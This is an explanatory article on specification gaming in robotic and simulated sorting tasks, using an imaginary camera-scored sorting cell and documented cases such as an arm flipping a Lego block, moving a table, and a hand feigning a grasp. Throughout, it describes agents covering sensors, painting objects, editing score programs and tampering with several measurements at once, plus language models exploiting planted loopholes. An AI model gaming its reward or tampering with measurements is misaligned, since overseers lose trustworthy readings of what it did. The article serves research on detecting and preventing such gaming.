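# Specification gaming by changing measured quantities in robotic and simulated sorting tasks

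## What does it mean to satisfy a measurement instead of a task?

Specification gaming is behaviour that meets the rule for completing a task without achieving what the person who wrote the rule wanted. Many researchers call it reward hacking. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) compare it to a student who gets full marks on homework by copying a classmate's correct answers but learns nothing. By then they had collected around 60 cases from AI research.

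A robot's score usually comes from a sensor, and the robot can move, turn or cover the things the sensor measures. So it may be able to get a good score by changing what the sensor picks up instead of doing the job.

### A sorting cell with one camera

Picture a robot arm over a table with ten red and ten blue blocks. Next to the table stand two bins, one for each colour. The red blocks consist of one plastic and the blue blocks of another, and a recycler wants them apart. A camera hangs above the bins. After every movement of the arm, a program counts the red and blue pixels inside the outline of each bin and works out a score:

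score = (red − blue pixels in the red bin) + (blue − red pixels in the blue bin)

If each bin fills 4,000 pixels of the picture and a block lying on a bin's grey floor shows 100 pixels of colour, a correct sort with no stacked blocks scores 2,000.

The standard terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a number. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines them. At each step, an agent (here the arm and its control software) takes an action and receives an observation, such as a camera image, along with a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to its next action based on everything it has done and observed so far. Its objective is to collect as much reward as possible. In the sorting cell, the reward is the change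 in the score since the last movement.

The specification is the rule, score or reward used to decide whether the task counts as done, which here is the pixel formula. A reading is the value that a sensor or test returns, such as 1,000 red pixels in the red bin. The measured quantity is the property of the world that the sensor or test measures, here the colour visible from above. The true outcome is what the recycler wanted, which was for every block that arrived red to end up in the red bin and every block that arrived blue to end up in the blue bin, whatever the pixel counts. A false positive is a reading that indicates success when the sort has failed.

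Someone instructing a sorting machine probably wouldn't think to specify blocks "that arrived red," because people who sort blocks don't normally paint them.

### Three ways to a good reading

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) models how the state of the blocks leads to a reward using two functions. In the simplest case, an observation function O turns the state of the world S into what the sensor records, and a reward function R turns that record into a number, so that reward = R(O(S)). A robot could interfere with S, O or R.

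The arm can change the object by painting a blue block red before dropping it in the red bin. If some blue blocks have a red label on one face, it can turn the label upwards instead. An unaltered blue block in the red bin loses 100 points, but one with red on top earns 100. The camera and the counting program both work correctly, but the colour on top no longer indicates which plastic the block is made of. A real policy did something close to this in a stacking task, when it flipped a block over instead of lifting it onto another.

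The arm can change what the camera records without changing the color of the blocks. It can lay a red block on top of a stray blue one, or push the stray under the lip of the bin, out of the camera's view. More crudely, it can hold a red card over the part of the lens that covers the red bin and a blue card over the rest, which raises the score to 8,000, four times the maximum for a perfect sort. Everitt and colleagues build a toy version of this trick, in which an agent earns reward for the diamonds visible in a goal area and can add fake diamonds to its own observations. They compare the fake diamonds to little pictures taped to the camera lens.

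An agent can also leave the blocks and the camera alone and overwrite the stored score, or edit the program that computes it so that blue pixels count as red. A robot arm over a table can do this only if something connects it to the computer, such as network access or a reset button within reach. Leike and colleagues list the reward model's code and the machine register that holds the reward among the parts an agent might interfere with. They called the examples known in 2018 "somewhat contrived", but that was before software agents had routine access to files.

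The best-known early statement of the idea is in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which imagines an office cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any messes. The robot might close its eyes or cover the messes with something it can't see through, and either would leave the office dirty. In general, the paper argues, the designer wants the outside world to be in some state, but the robot can confirm that state only through imperfect perception, so the reward ends up depending on what the robot perceives. The paper adds that every reward, however abstract, must be computed by something physical, "such as a sensor or a set of transistors", and an agent with enough reach could tamper with that too. Ring and Orseau had described a related idea in 2011, the "delusion box", a device that gives an agent control over its own observations.

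### Where gaming ends and tampering begins

Reward tampering is a narrower term than specification gaming. It means interfering with the process that computes the reward, or with the inputs to that process. Everitt and colleagues treat these as separate problems. Rewriting the pixel-counting program would be tampering with the reward function, while holding a card over the lens would be tampering with its input.

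*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "measurement tampering" for cases where an AI system subverts multiple measurements together so that a bad outcome looks good. Suppose the recycler puts a scale under each bin, because the two plastics differ in weight, and adds a second camera at the side. If the robot puts a red block on top of a blue one, the overhead camera still shows a correct sort, but the scale shows the wrong weight. The robot would commit measurement tampering if it also manipulated the readings from the scale and the side camera, so that all the instruments showed a correct sort that never happened.

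Researchers disagree on the boundaries between these categories. In their glossary, Roger and colleagues use reward hacking as the umbrella term for gaming and reward tampering. In gaming, bad behaviour earns a high reward under the developers' written rule. In reward tampering, the computer gives a high reward although the written rule would give a low one. They note that measurement tampering can count as either, depending on how precisely the reward is defined.

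The same arm movement with the red card can be specification gaming or reward tampering, depending on the written rule. If the rule gives one point per red pixel in the picture of the red bin, using the card follows it literally, and the robot has gamed the specification. If the rule gives 100 points per red block in the red bin, the card should earn nothing, and the robot has tampered with the reward.

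Everitt and colleagues run into a related difficulty. Early in their paper they exclude gaming from reward tampering, but later they describe input tampering as "a specific variety of gaming". Their test for input tampering partly explains the inconsistency. An agent tampers with an input when it pushes the relationship between the task and the observation beyond "its intended range of variation". A robot that correctly drops ten red blocks into a small bin will hide some of them from the camera, and nobody minds. But nobody specified the intended range, so it is unclear whether placing a red block on top of a stray blue one falls within it. Using the paint pot probably counts as input tampering, since it breaks the link between plastic and colour, even though the robot never touches the camera.

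Other papers use different categories. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, separate flawed rewards from environments with too few constraints, but call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy". *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) equates reward hacking with specification gaming, but also lists specification gaming as one of six categories of reward hacking.

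The label matters mostly because it points to a remedy. Leike and colleagues argue that a better reward model can in principle cure gaming, whereas tampering may call for stronger protection of the software, the hardware and the feedback. For a sorting cell, asking which link in the chain the robot altered is more useful. Locking the computer can stop a robot from editing the score file, which a better pixel formula can't do, but it won't stop the robot from covering the lens. The broad usage suits this approach best, because it calls the whole family specification gaming and treats reward tampering and measurement tampering as particular forms of it.

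### Reinforced gaming and planned gaming

Training can produce all of the block-covering behaviour above without any intent to deceive, although words such as "trick" and "fool" suggest that the robot has such intent.

At the start of training, the policy moves the arm more or less at random. Occasionally a red block lands on the bare floor of the red bin, which raises the score by 100, or on a stray blue block, which raises it by 200 because it adds 100 red pixels and hides 100 blue ones. The learning algorithm makes movements more likely when high reward follows them, so it strengthens covering a blue block more than placing a red block on the bare floor. Nothing in this process requires the policy to represent the camera, the recycler or the difference between a sorted bin and a bin that looks sorted. A complete sort would still score higher, at 2,000 against 1,900 with one blue block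 hidden, but training finds it only if the random tries happen to include the extra step of carrying the stray block across.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) simulates the imaginary cleaning robot in a grid of 25 cells with four patches of dirt and a disposal bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin or lay a rug over it. A sensor counts the cells it doesn't detect as dirty, which gives 20 for an untouched room and 24 at most. Osei trained a policy for 500 episodes on the sensor's count, with added hints that steered it towards dirt and, once it was carrying some, towards the bin. The trained policy scored 23, using the rug twice and delivering no dirt to the bin.

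Nobody had told the agent to hide dirt, but Osei put the rug in the room and trained on a single fixed layout. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement alone can produce gaming where there is an easy way to game the measure, but not how common such opportunities are. In a separate check over 20 random layouts, the sensor barely distinguished between two hand-written policies. The one that only hid dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor, and the one that always delivered it averaged 23.9.

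Dharna and colleagues write that a set of video-game agents with a similar habit "did not know that this behavior was undesirable". The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* goes further, arguing that reward for picking up trash strengthens an agent's routines for recognising, seeking and putting away trash but need not create any desire for reward. On this account, the block-covering policy would have a habit of putting red on blue and no interest in the reading. Everitt and colleagues instead ask what an agent that did maximise its observed reward would have reason to do. Such an agent has a motive to tamper whenever it can raise its reward by doing so. They expect this to matter mainly for systems capable enough to act on it. Researchers still disagree about which description better fits a capable trained agent.

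Planned gaming fits the second description. A planning agent has some model of how its score is calculated, predicts that covering the lens with a card would raise the score, and picks up the card for that reason. It can do this without having been rewarded for it before.

Some evidence pointing this way comes from language models rather than robots. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave models text games and a mock file system with planted loopholes, such as a hidden file containing the answer. Across twelve models and four types of loophole, about 17 percent of runs contained at least one exploit. Explicitly banning hacking lowered the rate in their tests but did not eliminate exploits. For most models and games, the rate rose as the game got harder. This increase fits an agent that compares ways to win better than one that acts from habit, though it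 doesn't prove that the models planned.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes exploits that a model learns in training from unintended behaviour in deployment, but says the first may often cause the second. A model may plan an exploit in deployment because training rewarded similar plans.

Giving the bins in the sorting cell glass floors and moving the camera underneath could distinguish a habit from a plan. A policy with a reinforced habit would keep laying red blocks on top of blue ones, even though the blue ones now face the camera. A planner that knew the camera had moved would put the red blocks at the bottom.

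Extra instruments should also separate the two. Roger and colleagues reserve the term "measurement tampering" for cases where the measurements are robust enough that they would not all fail together by chance, so making them fail takes some "intention" (the quotation marks are theirs). Random movements will rarely fool two cameras and a scale in the same attempt, so if the reward depends on all three agreeing, training will rarely have successful tampering to reinforce. If the recycler instead adds up the three readings, fooling any one instrument raises the reward, and training could build the full set of tricks one at a time without any plan.

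## How is a sorting task measured, and where can the reading and the sort come apart?

The cell with the red and blue blocks is imaginary, but in 2016 the Finnish company ZenRobotics described a prototype that worked in much the same way. The company's robots had been sorting waste on industrial sites since 2014 and had picked about 4,200 tons of metal, wood, stone and concrete off conveyor belts. *Classifying and sorting cluttered piles of unknown objects with robots* (Kujala, Lukka and Holopainen, 2016) presents the prototype, which taught itself to sort, with a camera checking the results. Robot learning has changed a great deal since then, but the paper sets out every step between a thrown object and the resulting number, and it includes a warning about how those steps could fail.

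### Purity, recovery and throughput

In a waste plant, each class of object has its own chute. Kujala and colleagues judge the result by three quantities, all based on weight. Purity is the share of a chute's contents that belongs there, and it determines whether the pile can be sold. Recovery is the share of a class that ends up in its correct chute, which matters to operators who want to send less to landfill. Throughput is the weight the system handles per unit of time, which determines how many robots the site needs.

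None of these works alone. In this example, the ten red and ten blue blocks from before all weigh the same, and we look only at the red bin.

| What the robot does | Contents of the red bin | Purity | Recovery of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops in one red block and stops | 1 red | 100% | 10% |
| Drops in four red blocks and stops | 4 red | 100% | 40% |
| Tips everything in | 10 red, 10 blue | 50% | 100% |
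| Sorts, but swaps one pair | 9 red, 1 blue | 90% | 90% |

If the score measures only purity, the best strategy is to place one block that is certainly red in the bin and then stop, because every further block could lower the score. If it measures only the recovery of red blocks, tipping the whole table into the bin quickly earns a perfect score. A score based only on throughput rewards moving weight anywhere. In all three cases the readings are correct and nobody has interfered with an instrument, so the fault lies in the specification.

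Multiplying purity by recovery helps, but tipping everything into one bin still scores higher than a clean sort of four blocks. The four rows score 0.10, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.81. A buyer of recycled plastic would probably take the four clean blocks and refuse the mixture. One fix is to give a bin its recovery rate as its score if its purity is at least 80 percent, and zero otherwise. The scores then become 0.10, 0.40, 0 and 0.90. However, ten red blocks with two blue ones are 83 percent pure, so they score 1.0, the same as a perfect sort.

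### From a pile of waste to a score

The ZenRobotics prototype uses a score of this general shape, but applies it to single grasps, before making them. One camera photographs the pile in colour and depth, and a fixed program draws a sample of 2,000 places where the gripper could close on something. For each one, two learned models estimate the chance of picking anything up and the mix of colours that will appear on a second conveyor belt, the drop zone, where the robot throws whatever it has picked. The program then computes:

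purity = expected pixels of the main colour ÷ expected pixels of all the target colours

score = f(purity) × expected pixels of the main colour × chance of success

The robot makes the grasp with the highest score. The function f strongly favours a purity above 80 percent, and Kujala and colleagues thought a real site would probably set the threshold much higher.

Suppose f is 1 when purity is above 80 percent and 0.1 when it is below. A grasp in the middle of a mixed heap might succeed 95 percent of the time and bring up 70 red pixels and 30 blue ones, which scores 0.1 × 70 × 0.95, or about 7. Pinching the tip of a red object might yield 100 red pixels but succeed only 20 percent of the time, for a score of 20. A firm grip that works 60 percent of the time and brings up 95 red pixels and 5 blue ones gets the highest score, 57. The last two factors, pixel count and success rate, keep the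 robot from making only cautious, perfectly pure picks. They substitute for recovery, which a camera over the drop zone cannot measure because the recovery rate divides by everything of that class that arrived, including what the robot left behind.

The models learn from footage that a second camera, above the drop zone, records for five seconds after each throw. A program works out how far away the bare belt is at each pixel and treats anything at least 6 mm nearer as an object. After filtering out noise, it chooses the frame with the largest volume of objects and counts the pixels in the colour ranges for red, yellow and blue-green. These counts become training data, and a parallel program keeps retraining both models from scratch on everything collected so far.

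Every step can miss objects. A flat sheet 5 mm thick counts as belt. An object isn't counted if it crosses the view before or after the chosen frame, lies underneath another object, or lands outside the area the engineers marked by hand.

The measure also uses visible area instead of weight. The objects in the experiment ranged from under 100 g to over 4 kg. Suppose the robot predicts red and throws a 100 g sheet of red plastic that shows 3,000 pixels, together with a 4 kg lump of blue concrete that shows 1,000. The pick is 75 percent red by pixels but about 2 percent red by weight. Kujala and colleagues found that the system worked significantly better when the colour model predicted each colour's share instead of its pixel count, and they used shares in the experiment. A red splinter and a red plank both have a red share of 100 percent, so a score based on shares doesn't depend on how much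 red material the robot delivers.

### The run of 1,743 pickups

The team spray-painted real and imitation waste in bright colours and sent it round a loop of conveyors so that the robot could keep picking from the same items. The robot made 1,743 pickups in eight half-hour sessions, roughly one every eight seconds, learning throughout. Kujala and colleagues report that it quickly learned to grasp objects and to predict which colour it was about to pick up.

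During this run, the robot predicted each object's colour and threw it onto the same belt as all the others, and the camera checked the prediction. The purity in the main results is therefore the share of visible pixels that matched the prediction, not the purity by weight of a pile in a chute, which is what a customer would pay for. In a separate test, the robot showed that it could separate objects by throwing those it predicted to be red to the other side of the conveyor.

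Kujala and colleagues say the method should be able to learn almost any sorting task. The only theoretical limit they name is that the system might learn to "fool the feedback processing". For example, it could throw several objects at once so that only the one of the right class is visible, perhaps because it lands on top of the others. Many of the robot's throws would then be impure but get excellent readings. The researchers did not observe this, but thought it might appear in a more complex task. They suggest some remedies, such as photographing the objects in flight.

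Hiding blue objects under red ones might not have appeared, partly because the learned part of the system only chooses where and how to grip. It could hide a blue object only by favouring grasps that happen to bring up a red object covering a blue one. The incentive is also weaker than in the imaginary cell, where covering a stray blue block won back the points lost to it. The ZenRobotics belt carries each throw away before the next, so hiding a blue object only avoids a penalty, and a clean red pick scores just as well. The incentive would be stronger in a pile so tangled that clean picks are rare, because mixed picks with the blue object covered would then score higher than those with it visible.

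The purity graph can't show whether the robot learned to bury blue objects under red ones. The graph comes from the same camera that supplies the feedback, so it would rise either way. To find out, someone would have to watch the throws or add another instrument.

One false reading occurred by accident when a blue object flew onto the second conveyor outside the camera's view and the feedback program did not detect it. If a red object landed in view during the same throw, the models learned from a pick labelled "pure red" that was really mixed. If nothing else landed there, they learned from a grasp labelled "empty" that had picked something up. A single case like this among 1,743 does little harm. But if some recognisable kind of grasp regularly sent blue objects out of view while red ones landed in view, the models would learn to rate that grasp highly even though it picked up both colours.

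### Where newer sorting robots get their feedback

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. These models learn largely by copying recorded demonstrations, and the sorting score is used only afterwards, to test them. In *Dynin-Robotics* (2026), robots place coloured cubes in boxes of the same colour, and a widely used model called π0.5 succeeds 83.5 percent of the time, compared with 96.5 percent for picking and placing fruit. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) tests several models, including π0.5, on a low-cost arm. None scores above 10 percent on selective colour sorting, although all score at least 70 percent on moving a pen.

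The two sorting figures can't be compared directly because the arms and tasks differ. Both tests suggest, though, that choosing the right object or place is harder for these models than carrying something. Purity and recovery figures would show whether a failed trial ended with a cube in the wrong box or on the floor, but a plain success rate doesn't. Still, a robot can't learn to game a score it never trains on.

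Feedback matters again when a robot keeps learning by trial and error. In *ALOE*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a two-armed robot on a task they call product sorting. The robot takes objects out of two bins and puts them on a conveyor belt, and an attempt succeeds when both bins are empty. The robot loses 1 point for each step and, for a failure, about as many points as there are steps in an average attempt. It succeeded 5 percent of the time after copying demonstrations, and 87 percent of the time over 60 trials after further training.

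The success rule does not depend on what the objects are. The left arm empties the left bin, the right arm empties the right bin, and everything goes to the same belt. Like the block-sorting robot that tips everything into one bin, this robot sends everything to one place, but here that is the assigned task. The 87 percent measures whether the robot can clear two bins without fumbling, not how accurately it separates products.

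An empty bin could also be a misleading reading, because its contents may have ended up on the floor. Yang and colleagues partly address this by listing failures such as letting go of an object in mid-air, grasping nothing, or hitting the bin. A human operator is also present while the robot collects its training data, and completes the task by remote control when the robot makes a recoverable mistake.

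Warehouse robots can draw on records of their own work. Aida, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex 2.0*, describe a system from the company Sereact whose tests include separating items from trash and sorting screws. Before moving, it generates several possible futures and gives each one a score:

score = expected progress − λ × risk of failure + β × chance of completion

The weights λ and β set how much risk and completion count. The robot then follows the predicted future with the highest score. The ZenRobotics prototype did something similar when it predicted the colours of 2,000 possible grasps and made the best one. The Sereact scoring module differs in its training data, which comes from earlier runs by working robots. Its values for progress, risk and completion come from "operational telemetry", the data that robots log as they run.

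Aida and colleagues treat these logs as the true outcomes. That is reasonable for a jam or a lost grip, which a robot's own sensors can often detect, but an item's class is harder to establish. A vacuum gauge can show that a suction cup held on to something, but it would give the same reading for a returned shoe and a crumpled wrapper. A log can record that an item went into the right bin only if a person or instrument identified the item, and that identification could be wrong. Other projects use a model to score the task from camera images, as *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does.

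### Scores from a simulator and scores from a face

A simulator can compute the reward without relying on a camera image. *Explainable robotic systems* (Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated arm that sorts six objects from a central table onto two side tables, one for each class. The policy receives only a 64 × 64 pixel image. The reward depends on which object is on which table, which a simulator can read from its own state. In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, the policy still receives the image O(S), but the reward is R(S), which does not depend on O. Covering the lens would therefore remove the policy's view of the objects without increasing the reward.

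A simulator's records can't correct a badly chosen scoring rule. Cruz and colleagues give 0.4 for each of the first five objects sorted correctly and 1 for finishing, so a perfect run earns 3. A mistake deducts 1 and ends the attempt. After 18 steps, the fewest in which the arm can finish, every further step deducts 0.01. Leaving later rewards aside, an object worth 0.4 is worth attempting only if the policy has better than a 71 percent chance of sorting it correctly. Idling is lightly penalised by comparison, since a hundred extra steps carry the same penalty as one error. These rewards favour high purity and low recovery when the policy is uncertain. The designer may want that, but it results from the choice of rewards, however accurate the simulator is.

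*CiRL* (2025), a set of simulated recycling tasks, simplifies sorting further. In its more realistic waste-sorting task, an arm must move an object to a fixed point on a table, which stands for the bin. The simulator tracks the object's exact position, but the task has no second class or second bin, so a policy could master it without being able to tell glass from paper.

Simulator records aren't available for a physical robot, but people can partly replace them because they know what a can is and usually notice when one goes missing. *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020) combines a written reward with a teacher's judgments of right or wrong in a simulated sorting task, and points out that the two can contradict each other.

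In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measure how well a robot sorts from the facial expressions of people watching it. The robot should put aluminium cans in a recycling bin, and it earns 2 points for each can and loses 1 for anything else. Fourteen people watched it carry out preset movements, some of them mistakes, knowing that their pay depended on how well it did. A neural network trained on reactions to a simple taxi game scored their expressions, and the researchers ranked eight movements by average score. This ranking agreed fairly well with the true one, with a correlation of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would give.

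The measured quantity is the watcher's expression, which depends on what the watcher noticed and wanted. Tying the watchers' pay to the robot's earnings made them want it to do well, at least in the laboratory. Expressions are also hard to read. When six of the researchers tried to work out the rewards in the taxi game from recordings of people's faces, only one did significantly better than chance. Cui and colleagues warn that people who know about the system could fake reactions to manipulate it. Conversely, a robot that learned from faces could learn to do whatever pleases the watcher, including dropping the wrong object where the watcher isn't looking. The experiment couldn't show this, because the robot's movements in the can task were fixed in advance.

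### What makes an object belong in the red bin?

So far, each object has had a definite class, and the difficulty was in reading it. The class is less certain in the ZenRobotics experiment, where Kujala and colleagues spray-painted the objects and used colour as a stand-in for a fuller recognition system. If someone had repainted a yellow plank red halfway through, the camera would have counted it as red. That reading would have been correct under the experiment's rules, since paint alone determined an object's class. In a waste plant that sorts wood from concrete, the same paint would change the reading but not the material.

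In *Disguised Queries*, on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a factory worker who sorts objects from a conveyor belt. Blue eggs, or "bleggs", go in one bin, and red cubes, or "rubes", go in the other. Bleggs are also furry, flexible and opaque, while rubes are smooth, hard and slightly translucent. The worker later learns that the purpose may be to separate two metals useful to industry, since bleggs contain vanadium and rubes contain palladium. But about 2 percent of ordinary-looking bleggs contain palladium instead.

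Suppose that 100 bleggs and 100 rubes come down the belt, and that no rube contains vanadium. Sorting by colour gives a blegg bin in which 98 of the 100 objects contain vanadium, which most factories would accept. Now suppose that a robot with blue paint does the sorting, and its score is the number of blue objects in the blegg bin. If it paints 50 rubes and adds them, its score rises from 100 to 150. Every object in the bin is blue, so purity by colour is still 100 percent, but purity by vanadium has dropped from 98 percent to about 65 percent (98 of 150).

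Before any rubes are painted, counting blue objects, counting furry objects and counting objects that contain vanadium would all give nearly the same score, because the three rules match on all but 2 percent of ordinary bleggs. No amount of ordinary data would show which rule was intended. A painted rube is blue, cubic, smooth and full of palladium, so the color rule counts it and the other two don't. A check on shape or fur would catch the trick, because paint changes only color and leaves the features that normally go with it unchanged.

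Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, calls this kind of breakdown "model splintering". In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, he says it happens when the features behind a goal or reward no longer hold. Some cases are easy, such as recognising that a car in a new colour is still a car. His harder example is a set of pictures in which smiling people are captioned "happy" and unsmiling people "sad". An AI can earn its reward by using either the faces or the captions, and the choice makes no difference until the AI can change the captions.

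The right class depends on what the sorting is for. Yudkowsky's essay argues that it should not always be the hidden property, such as the metal or the plastic. A blegg that contains palladium belongs in the rube bin if the factory is sorting for metal. But bleggs, including those with palladium, also tend to glow faintly in the dark, so somebody who wanted glowing objects should treat it as a blegg. A recycler who buys red plastic loses money on a blue block painted red. A toymaker who needs ten red blocks for a set may be happy with the same block, and the robot that painted it has then done useful work.

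Features can also stop occurring together for reasons unrelated to the robot. A supplier might send a batch of purple bleggs, of which, in Yudkowsky's story, 95 percent contain vanadium instead of 98. Such a change is as likely to lower a colour score as to raise it, whereas a robot that learns from the score learns to make changes that raise it. The scored feature is therefore the most likely to stop occurring with the others.

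## Which robots have changed the measured quantity instead of doing the task?

Most of the robots known to have changed the measured quantity instead of doing the task are simulated arms that were given stacking, pushing and grasping tasks. The best-documented case is a stacking task for which the researchers published the exact rewards. The arm had to move a Lego block, much as a sorting robot would.

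### The block that the arm turned over

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo block and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. At first, the arm received a reward of 1 for stacking the blocks and 0 otherwise. It learned nothing because random movements almost never stacked the blocks, so training had no success to reinforce. The researchers then added smaller rewards for partial progress (reward shaping).

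| Stage | What the program checks | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The point where the fingertips would meet is close to the first block | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first block is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The first block is on the second | 1 |

The paper says that a block can reach the height required by the grasp check only if the arm is holding it. But Krakovna and colleagues explain that one version of the check measured the height of the block's bottom face. When the arm flipped the block over, that face ended up on top, high enough to count as a grasp, so the arm earned the grasping reward without lifting the block.

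Krakovna and colleagues said the arm earned a fixed reward for any height of the bottom face above 3 cm, so flipping the block where it lay was an easier way to earn the same reward than putting it upside down on top of the other block. They explained this after a reader asked why the arm hadn't stacked the block upside down. They had originally written that the arm was rewarded for the height of the bottom face, which sounds as if higher was better.

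Stacking would have earned the arm a higher score than flipping the block. The rewards accrue at every step. If the arm flips the block at step 30 and keeps earning the grasping reward for the remaining 120 steps, it collects 120 × 0.25 = 30 points. An arm that finishes stacking at step 50 collects at least 100. Training probably settled on the flip because it was easier to find.

Popov and colleagues mention two other failures from the same design work. In one, the arm learned to grasp the block in a way that made stacking impractical. In the other, it held on to the block and never stacked it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. The readings were correct in both cases because the arm really was holding the block, whereas the flip produced a false positive.

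The researchers found the flip while designing the rewards and show it in a video. Given their explanation, an obvious fix is to measure from a different point. Krakovna and colleagues propose a fuller specification, in which the block's top face must also be above its bottom face, and its bottom face must line up with the top of the other block.

Popov and colleagues also trained the arm without the grasping reward. They started attempts at random points along the path of a controller that could already stack, so the arm was sometimes only a few movements from finishing. It could then learn the whole task from the original reward, which was 1 for a stack and 0 for anything else, including flipping the block.

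### The table that moved with the block

In FetchPush, another simulated task, an arm has to push a block to a target position on a table. OpenAI introduced the task in *Ingredients for robotics research*, with a default reward of −1 until the block reaches the target and 0 once it is there. The block counts as having reached the target when it is within 5 cm of it, according to documentation from the Farama Foundation, which now maintains the software.

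Victoria Krakovna's list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, includes a simulated robot arm that got a block to its target by moving the table the block was on. The entry credits Chopra, who reported the behavior on the simulation software's GitHub page in 2018. The target was a set of coordinates in the simulated room, so it stayed in place when the table moved.

The reading was correct because the block was at those coordinates. Whether the arm failed depends on what the target was for. If the block had to be at a certain spot in the room, the arm succeeded, though in an odd way. If the target represented a place on a workbench, that place moved with the block, so the block got no closer to it. People who ask for a block to be pushed across a table usually assume the table will stay still.

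The training method, hindsight experience replay, may have helped the arm learn to move the table. When an attempt misses its target, the method also treats it as a successful attempt to move the block to wherever the block ended up. A shove that moved the table and the block half a metre to the left would therefore count as a good way to move a block half a metre to the left.

The list entry doesn't record how Chopra noticed the behaviour or whether anyone corrected it. Fixing the table in place would prevent it. Measuring the block's position relative to the table would also work, because that position doesn't change when the two move together.

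A sorting robot could similarly raise its score by swapping its bins. Suppose the program treats the left bin in the picture as the red one and the right bin as the blue one, and the arm has put every block in the wrong bin. Swapping the bins would give a perfect score, although all the red blocks would still be in the blue bin.

### The hand that seemed to hold a ball

The third case had no written formula for success. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with people's judgments. A person watches two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network called a reward model then learns to assign rewards that would explain these choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it assigns to the two clips, it predicts:

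chance that the person prefers clip 1 = e^R₁ ÷ (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the first clip's rewards total 2 and the second's total 1, for instance, it predicts that the person will pick the first clip about 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions fit people's choices. Meanwhile, the policy learns to maximize the predicted reward, and its new behaviour supplies more clips for people to compare. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot tasks.

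OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same project, describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but instead hovered in front of it, where the two seemed to touch in the camera's view. The measured quantity was how the scene looked from one camera, and a flat picture gives little sense of the distance between the hand and the ball. People would have preferred clips in which the hand seemed to hold the ball, and the reward model would have learned to reward that appearance.

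The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. OpenAI says this addressed the problem, but doesn't report how often the hand had only appeared to grasp the object before the change, or whether this happened afterwards.

People watching the hand from the same camera would have kept approving the false grasp, so asking them for more comparisons would have reinforced the reward model's mistake. Christiano and colleagues found that fresh comparisons can correct other mistakes. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. A person who sees such a rally can mark it down because the fault is visible.

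A camera above a sorting bin has the same weakness, because a red block held over the bin can look much like one lying in it.

### A robot that practised by changing its readings

*Simple Sensor Intentions for Exploration* (Hertweck, Riedmiller and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that was assigned to change a sensor reading. The robot was an arm with a two-fingered gripper, working over a 20 cm square basket that held a coloured block, while three cameras filmed the scene. One of its tasks was to lift the block, which earned a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. An untrained arm would almost never earn that reward, a problem Popov and colleagues also had with stacking.

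Popov and colleagues had rewarded steps towards the goal. Hertweck and colleagues gave the robot side tasks that consisted only of driving a sensor value up or down. For the cameras, a program picked out the pixels in the block's colour range and calculated their average position, both across and down the picture. Call either of these positions z. One kind of side task rewards the robot for getting z close to a chosen value, usually the highest or lowest possible:

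reward = 1 − |z − chosen value| ÷ (highest z − lowest z)

The other kind rewards a change in z since the previous step:

reward = (z now − z before) ÷ (highest z − lowest z)

Suppose the picture is 100 pixels wide and the block appears as a red patch centred at pixel 20. If the side task is to move the patch as far right as possible, the first formula gives 0.2 per step at the start and 0.8 per step once the robot has pushed the patch to pixel 80. The second formula gives 0.6 in total for the same push and subtracts 0.6 if the robot pushes the block back. Hertweck and colleagues included this penalty so that the robot couldn't earn endless reward by moving the block back and forth.

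These formulas have no term for the block or the gripper, but the arm usually has to push the block to move the red patch across the picture. Moving the patch up the picture may mean lifting the block, depending on the camera angle. The side tasks therefore keep the arm busy with the block instead of waving in the air.

Each side task has its own policy. The robot switches between policies during an attempt and stores everything that happens in a shared memory. The policy for the main task learns from all of that memory. If the arm happens to lift the block while trying to move the red patch, the main policy gets an example of success that it might never have produced by itself.

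With this method, a physical arm learned from scratch to grasp and lift a block. Fitted with a cup instead of a gripper, it learned to play ball-in-a-cup, a game in which the player swings a ball into the air and catches it. A simulated arm also learned to stack two blocks of different colours.

The robot could probably cheat at the side tasks. If the gripper covers the left half of the block, for example, the average position of the visible red pixels shifts right although the block hasn't moved. That would waste some practice time but do little other harm, because nobody wanted the red patch on the right for its own sake.

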